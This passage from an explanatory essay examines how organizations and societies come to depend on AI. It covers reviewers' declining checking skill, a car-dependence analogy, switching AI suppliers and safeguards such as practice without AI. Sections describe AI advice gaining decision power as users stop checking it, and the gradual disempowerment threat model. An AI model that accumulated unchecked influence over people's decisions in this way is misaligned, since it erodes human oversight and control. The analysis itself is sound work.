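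**Checking.** Suppose a share $e$ of AI drafts contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those errors. The share of drafts that go out with an error is

$$e \times (1 - d)$$

If 10 percent of an AI's drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, 2 percent of drafts go out with an error. If the reviewer's skill declines until she catches only half, 5 percent do. But if the AI meanwhile improves so that only 2 percent of its drafts contain an error, the weaker reviewer lets through only 1 percent. A decline in checking skill is therefore most dangerous when it happens faster than the AI improves.

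As AI improves, reviewers may also catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, because those errors are subtler. Among the developers Shen and Tamkin studied, debugging skills suffered most, and people need those skills to check AI code. In some professions, checking is a legal duty. The U.S. patent office, for example, holds practitioners responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, including text that AI wrote (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

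How much harm the loss of a skill does through outages depends on how often the AI is unavailable. If the Polish figures are right, doctors who are used to AI find adenomas in 6 fewer patients out of every 100 when they work without it. If the software fails 1 percent of the time and finds just one more adenoma per 100 patients when it works, patients are still better off on average. The calculation changes for work where a single failure is a disaster, or if a company might lose the tool for months. In those cases an organization needs enough people in practice to keep the essential work going, though not everyone.

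**Training successors.** Today's experts learned partly by doing the simple work that AI now does, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms employ fewer beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that students who never understood fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them.

Beginners can learn while using AI, as the customer-service agents seem to have done, so a firm can train them without banning it. But the firm has to check whether they are learning, because it can't tell from good drafts. Nordqvist suggests asking employees to review a prepared example before they consult the assistant. The patent trial tested lawyers this way only at the end, so it doesn't show whether doing this regularly would help juniors learn.

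## Where the comparison between cars and AI holds and fails

A person without a car in a suburb is worse off than they would be if nobody drove, because shops and services have moved to distances that suit drivers. The computer scientist Alan Dix calls this "car poverty" in *The Abomination of AI* and argues that AI also changes life for people who never choose to use it. A graduate who avoids AI may still find fewer junior jobs, and a department head who has never opened a chatbot may still expect reports by the third working day. The blogger clefourrier makes a similar comparison in *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?* with American cities, which lost their corner stores as people rebuilt the cities around cars.

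These are arguments by analogy. The table tests the analogy on seven features that keep people driving.

| Feature | Cars | AI equivalent | Evidence for the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of assets | Streets last for centuries | Models last months, but staffing and training gaps last years | Strong for models, moderate for staffing |
| Legal rules that require it | Parking minimums, single-use zoning | Employers' rules that staff must use AI | Clear for a few technology companies |
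| Loss of alternatives | Nearby shops and frequent buses disappear | Fewer people learn to do the work unaided | Moderate, from American hiring data |
| Habit | The usual situation sets off the drive | People stop trying or checking for themselves | Short experiments, with mixed results |
| Formative experience | Teenagers during the 1970s oil crises drove less decades later | Beginners who have always worked with AI | Too early for a test over decades |
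| Interests that defend it | Carmakers, road builders, homeowners | AI companies, their investors, governments | Inferred mostly from incentives |
| Cost of return | Moving house or rebuilding the suburb | Rehiring and retraining | A few cases, such as Klarna |

Some of these equivalents are looser than they look. A parking minimum applies to every builder in a city, but an employer's rule about AI applies only inside the company, and a new manager can drop it. A closer match would be a court or regulator expecting every doctor or auditor to use AI. Working without it would then be a legal risk, and the expectation might outlast the reasons for it, as Seattle's 1923 zoning map did.

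The comparison holds better for the interests involved. Mattioli and colleagues describe "state dependence", in which governments protect the car industry even without lobbying, because jobs, tax revenue and growth depend on it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) sees a similar alliance around AI, made up of technology companies, investors and defense agencies in the United States, with a parallel effort in China. These groups would have a reason to defend reliance on AI, but that doesn't show how much they could achieve.

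### Short-lived tools and long-lived arrangements

Streets can outlast the buildings along them by centuries, but AI models are replaced within months, and an employee can change AI tools without moving house. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks.

Short-lived tools can leave long-lived arrangements, as the streetcars of Los Angeles did. With AI, team sizes, deadlines and a missing generation of trained staff are more likely to last than the software itself. A profession that takes five years to train a junior might need five to fifteen years to recover its ability to work without AI. That is much longer than a software contract, but shorter than the many decades it takes to replace half of a suburb's buildings.

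AI also keeps improving. A wider highway fills up and loses most of its advantage, whereas a company that relied on AI agents in March 2026 had better ones by October. Reliance may therefore remain the better choice as long as AI keeps improving. The improvement also makes going back harder. If AI cuts the time for a report from ten hours to three, losing it adds seven hours per report, and if a later version cuts the time to one hour, losing it adds nine. A firm would then go back only for reasons other than quality, such as a higher price or lost access.

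### Changing the supplier

The Pentagon had to replace a major AI supplier in 2026. In February it declared Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's refusal to lift safety limits. Anthropic said that lifting them could allow uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting, the Pentagon planned to remove the company's products by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, including a data platform run by the software company Palantir. It stopped using Anthropic's products about eight months after the designation.

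Eight months is a long time to change software, but very short compared with the time it takes to change a suburb. However, the Pentagon replaced only an input. It widened its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI portal that already had Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff could keep relying on AI for the same kinds of work, much as a household that buys an electric car still drives to the same supermarket.

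Many AI customers can switch providers faster. Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, commonly use several at once. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software with AI can leave its AI provider more easily than it could leave a packaged product, because several providers offer similar models and the firm keeps its code.

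*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes larger obstacles to switching. In the mid-2025 data it cites, closed models, which customers can use only through a provider, processed about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter. Closed models cost about six times as much as open models, which anyone can download (the prices the paper quotes imply eight times), and open models performed about 90 percent as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so many users probably stayed because the 10 percent difference in performance mattered to them. If a closed model completes 90 tasks in 100 and an open one completes 81, the open one leaves nearly twice as many failures to fix. The paper also reports that a startup called Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, so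 a large enough price difference can outweigh the obstacles to switching.

Reducing the need for AI is different from changing suppliers. The hypothetical finance team has two analysts, who check 16 AI drafts in three days. Doing the work without AI would take 11 more people, whichever supplier the company used. Suppose instead that each of the 12 divisions accepted a report every second month, the team had five days to finish each month's reports, and the company retrained the two analysts to write a report in 10 hours. Six reports a month would take 60 of the 80 hours the analysts have in those five days. The team could still use AI, but could also manage without it.

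### When the tool makes the decision

A driver decides where a car goes, but an AI system can make decisions for its user. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a manager asks an AI system which of two suppliers to choose, and reads its reasoning before she agrees. After fifty good answers, she approves the fifty-first without reading it, so the system has made the decision even though the software hasn't changed. A safety check before launch that looked for harm from single answers would miss this, because trust builds over many conversations.

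Human checking may become harder to sustain as AI improves. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper mainly about energy, cites work by Bastani and Cachon on how more reliable AI can make human oversight more expensive. Part of the reason may be that reviewers find fewer errors. A careful reviewer who spends five minutes on each draft finds a serious error every 50 minutes if one draft in ten contains one, but only every 83 hours if one in a thousand does, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

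*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models how sensible individual choices could produce a bad result for everyone. A person who delegates to AI gets the benefit

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

where $n_A$ is the number of people who delegate, $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort and $r$ is the gain from working the same way as others. The model assumes that $P_A$ falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

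Suppose a task takes 10 hours unaided and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and that AI cuts the effort to 2.5 hours. Even if the success rate with AI falls to 60 percent once everyone delegates, each person still gets 0.24 successes per hour of effort, compared with 0.09 without AI. Nobody has a reason to stop, even without any added benefit from doing what others do. Whether that is bad depends on who is harmed by the failures. A failed draft that its author throws away does little harm, but an error in a medical record harms a patient who saved no time. The model shows how the trap could work, but it is not evidence that quality is falling.

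### The gradual disempowerment argument

The same kind of reasoning can apply to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
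2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
4. Where existing incentives already reward harm, AI may follow them more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads from one area to another. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and win laws that raise its profits.
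6. If economies, states and cultures drift far enough together, people may become unable to influence what happens to them or even to secure basic necessities, and may never recover.

Kulveit's basic claim in the post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* is that institutions serve people largely because people are useful to them. For example, most consumers can buy coffee because somebody pays them for their work. Labor receives about 60 percent of U.S. national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, much less of that money would go to ordinary workers.

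Suppose a government gets $60 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages and could save $3 by cutting school funding. If the cut lowered future wages by 10 percent, the government would lose $6, so it would reject the cut even if it cared nothing for children. If AI did most of the work and wages supplied only $5 of the $100, the same cut would lose the government 50 cents, less than the $3 it saved.

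Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue as a partial precedent. These states tax their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. The precedent is suggestive at best, because these states differ from others in many other ways, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

Competition is the main reason people would hand over so much. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind a rival. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover more necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real AI use, suggests that the first competitors will be teams of people and AI. If those teams win while their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift from those values before AI replaces anyone entirely.

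### Would people really lose control?

Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so they would have less power to make it keep its promises.

In his rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose out. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest the income for them. He worries instead that power would become concentrated in a few hands. He also thinks that if AI were well aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended, leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them. He expects that the few countries and companies leading in AI could coordinate. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme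 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that every AI system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted. A bank's AI could approve exactly the loans the bank wanted, and a ministry's AI could write exactly the rules the ministry wanted, without giving borrowers or citizens any say. This is a good reply for ordinary people, but a weaker one for the heads of the bank and the ministry, who could presumably still change the instructions.

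Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish or incompetent. That may well be true of many decisions, but a good decision-maker can become a bad one, so people need some way to take back control of those decisions.

Davidson and Jedlička also disagree about whether people would respond in time. Davidson expects a gradual process to leave room for a response. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that usually accompany a major technology. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people decide whether to walk through.

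The freeway revolts stopped some roads, but many others were already open, and the suburbs around them are still there. The protesters had power over officials who needed their votes and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people could lose this kind of power, so the revolts' success offers only limited reassurance about AI.

The last premise is the least certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, which is permanent only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. The argument that dependence could concentrate power is stronger. Owners and officials could gain a great deal from institutions that needed fewer people, while everyone else would have less to bargain with.

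### Why nobody minds depending on writing

People depend on writing far more than on AI. Few could run a business or a court from memory, and almost nobody regrets losing that ability. Cities would stop working within days without electricity. If these dependences are harmless, perhaps dependence on AI will be too. Seto and colleagues make the related point that lock-in is neutral in itself.

This is a strong objection, and it rules out treating dependence or deskilling as harmful in itself. Dependence can do harm if it has hidden drawbacks, if a few people control what others depend on, or if people have no workable way to end it.

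People can't practically give up writing, but nobody can switch it off or raise its price, and its drawbacks are easy to see. Being unable to give something up therefore isn't enough to make depending on it harmful. It mainly makes other problems harder to escape. Drivers in a car-dependent suburb, for example, bear harms from pollution and long distances that their fuel bills don't include, and in 2026 the closure of one strait raised the price of their trips.

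Electricity is more harmful than the objection assumes. For decades, households used coal power without seeing the cost of its carbon emissions on their bills. But that harm came mostly from the fuel, so cleaner power stations can remove it without people using less electricity. The danger of concentrated control is also smaller where regulators limit what a local monopoly can charge.

Modern societies already accept less visible dependences. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda describes two failures in November 2026, neither linked to AI. Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. Routine software changes caused both. Services recovered within about a day, which supports the view that people can live with such risks, but Roda is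 concerned that AI now helps to change software faster than people can check it.

Compared with writing, AI has worse hidden harms and leaves users with less control, but for now it is easier to give up. The hidden harms include errors passed on to other people and beginners who never learn the work. Control of AI is fairly concentrated, and the Pentagon dispute shows that a disagreement over terms can end access. Most organizations could still stop using AI, but this becomes harder when they cut the staff who could do the work. Unlike electricity, AI can also influence its users' judgment, including their judgment about whether to keep relying on it.

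### Safeguards for organizations

An organization can lose access to its AI for a few hours in an outage or permanently in a dispute, and its staff can lose the ability to check the AI. These losses need different safeguards.

**Practice without AI** keeps some people able to do and check the work. The skill trials support it indirectly. People who did the thinking themselves tended to learn more, but the trials compared ways of learning and did not test regular practice. People take drills less seriously than real work, so the finance team could instead write two of its 16 monthly reports without AI. Those two would take 10 hours each and the others three hours each, for a total of 62 hours, but the two analysts have only 48 hours between them before the deadline. The company would need a third analyst or a later deadline, and would lose some of the savings that made it dependent.

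Practice without AI should cover the tasks where a mistake or an interruption would do serious harm. There is little point in keeping everyone able to format a spreadsheet by hand. Managers would also have to stop penalizing people for the hours they spend working without AI.

**Fallback procedures** are plans for what staff will do when the AI tool fails. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, reports that AI creates problems that traditional IT backups don't solve. For instance, restoring lost files doesn't restore a team's ability to do the work. A second AI supplier is a sensible fallback for a long dispute with the main supplier, and the Pentagon's experience suggests preparing it well before a dispute starts. When several services fail at once, as in September 2026, a model on the company's own computers is a better fallback. Only trained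 people can cover a complete loss of AI, so fallback procedures partly depend on staff practising the work without it.

**Portable data** makes it easier to change suppliers. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured part of the cost of switching by comparing what two AI services charged to process the same conversation history. The customer's existing service had kept a processed copy, while the new service had never seen the history. The new service charged about 13 times as much for a short history and 26 times as much for a long one.

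This compares the price of a first message to the new service with that of a repeat message to the existing one, which already has a stored copy. Without that copy, the existing service would have charged nearly twice as much as the new one. The customer pays the extra cost only once, because the new service can then store a copy too, and the researchers conclude that price creates no real obstacle to switching. They did not measure how long it takes to rewrite instructions or retrain staff, or whether the new model does the job equally well.

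Firms also need to keep more than their data portable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns of "software production lock-in", in which organizations tie their processes, tests and skills to one AI platform. It recommends keeping options open for models, agent software, interfaces and evaluation procedures as well as data. Evaluation may be the easiest place to start. A firm that keeps a few hundred past cases with known answers can test a new supplier in days and use the same cases to check how well its staff do without AI.

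Portable data and interchangeable models make it easier for a firm to replace one AI model with another, but they don't reduce its need for AI. A firm could switch models easily and still have nobody who can do the work without AI.

None of these measures would stop gradual disempowerment, because each protects only one organization. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopted these limits alone could lose influence to others.
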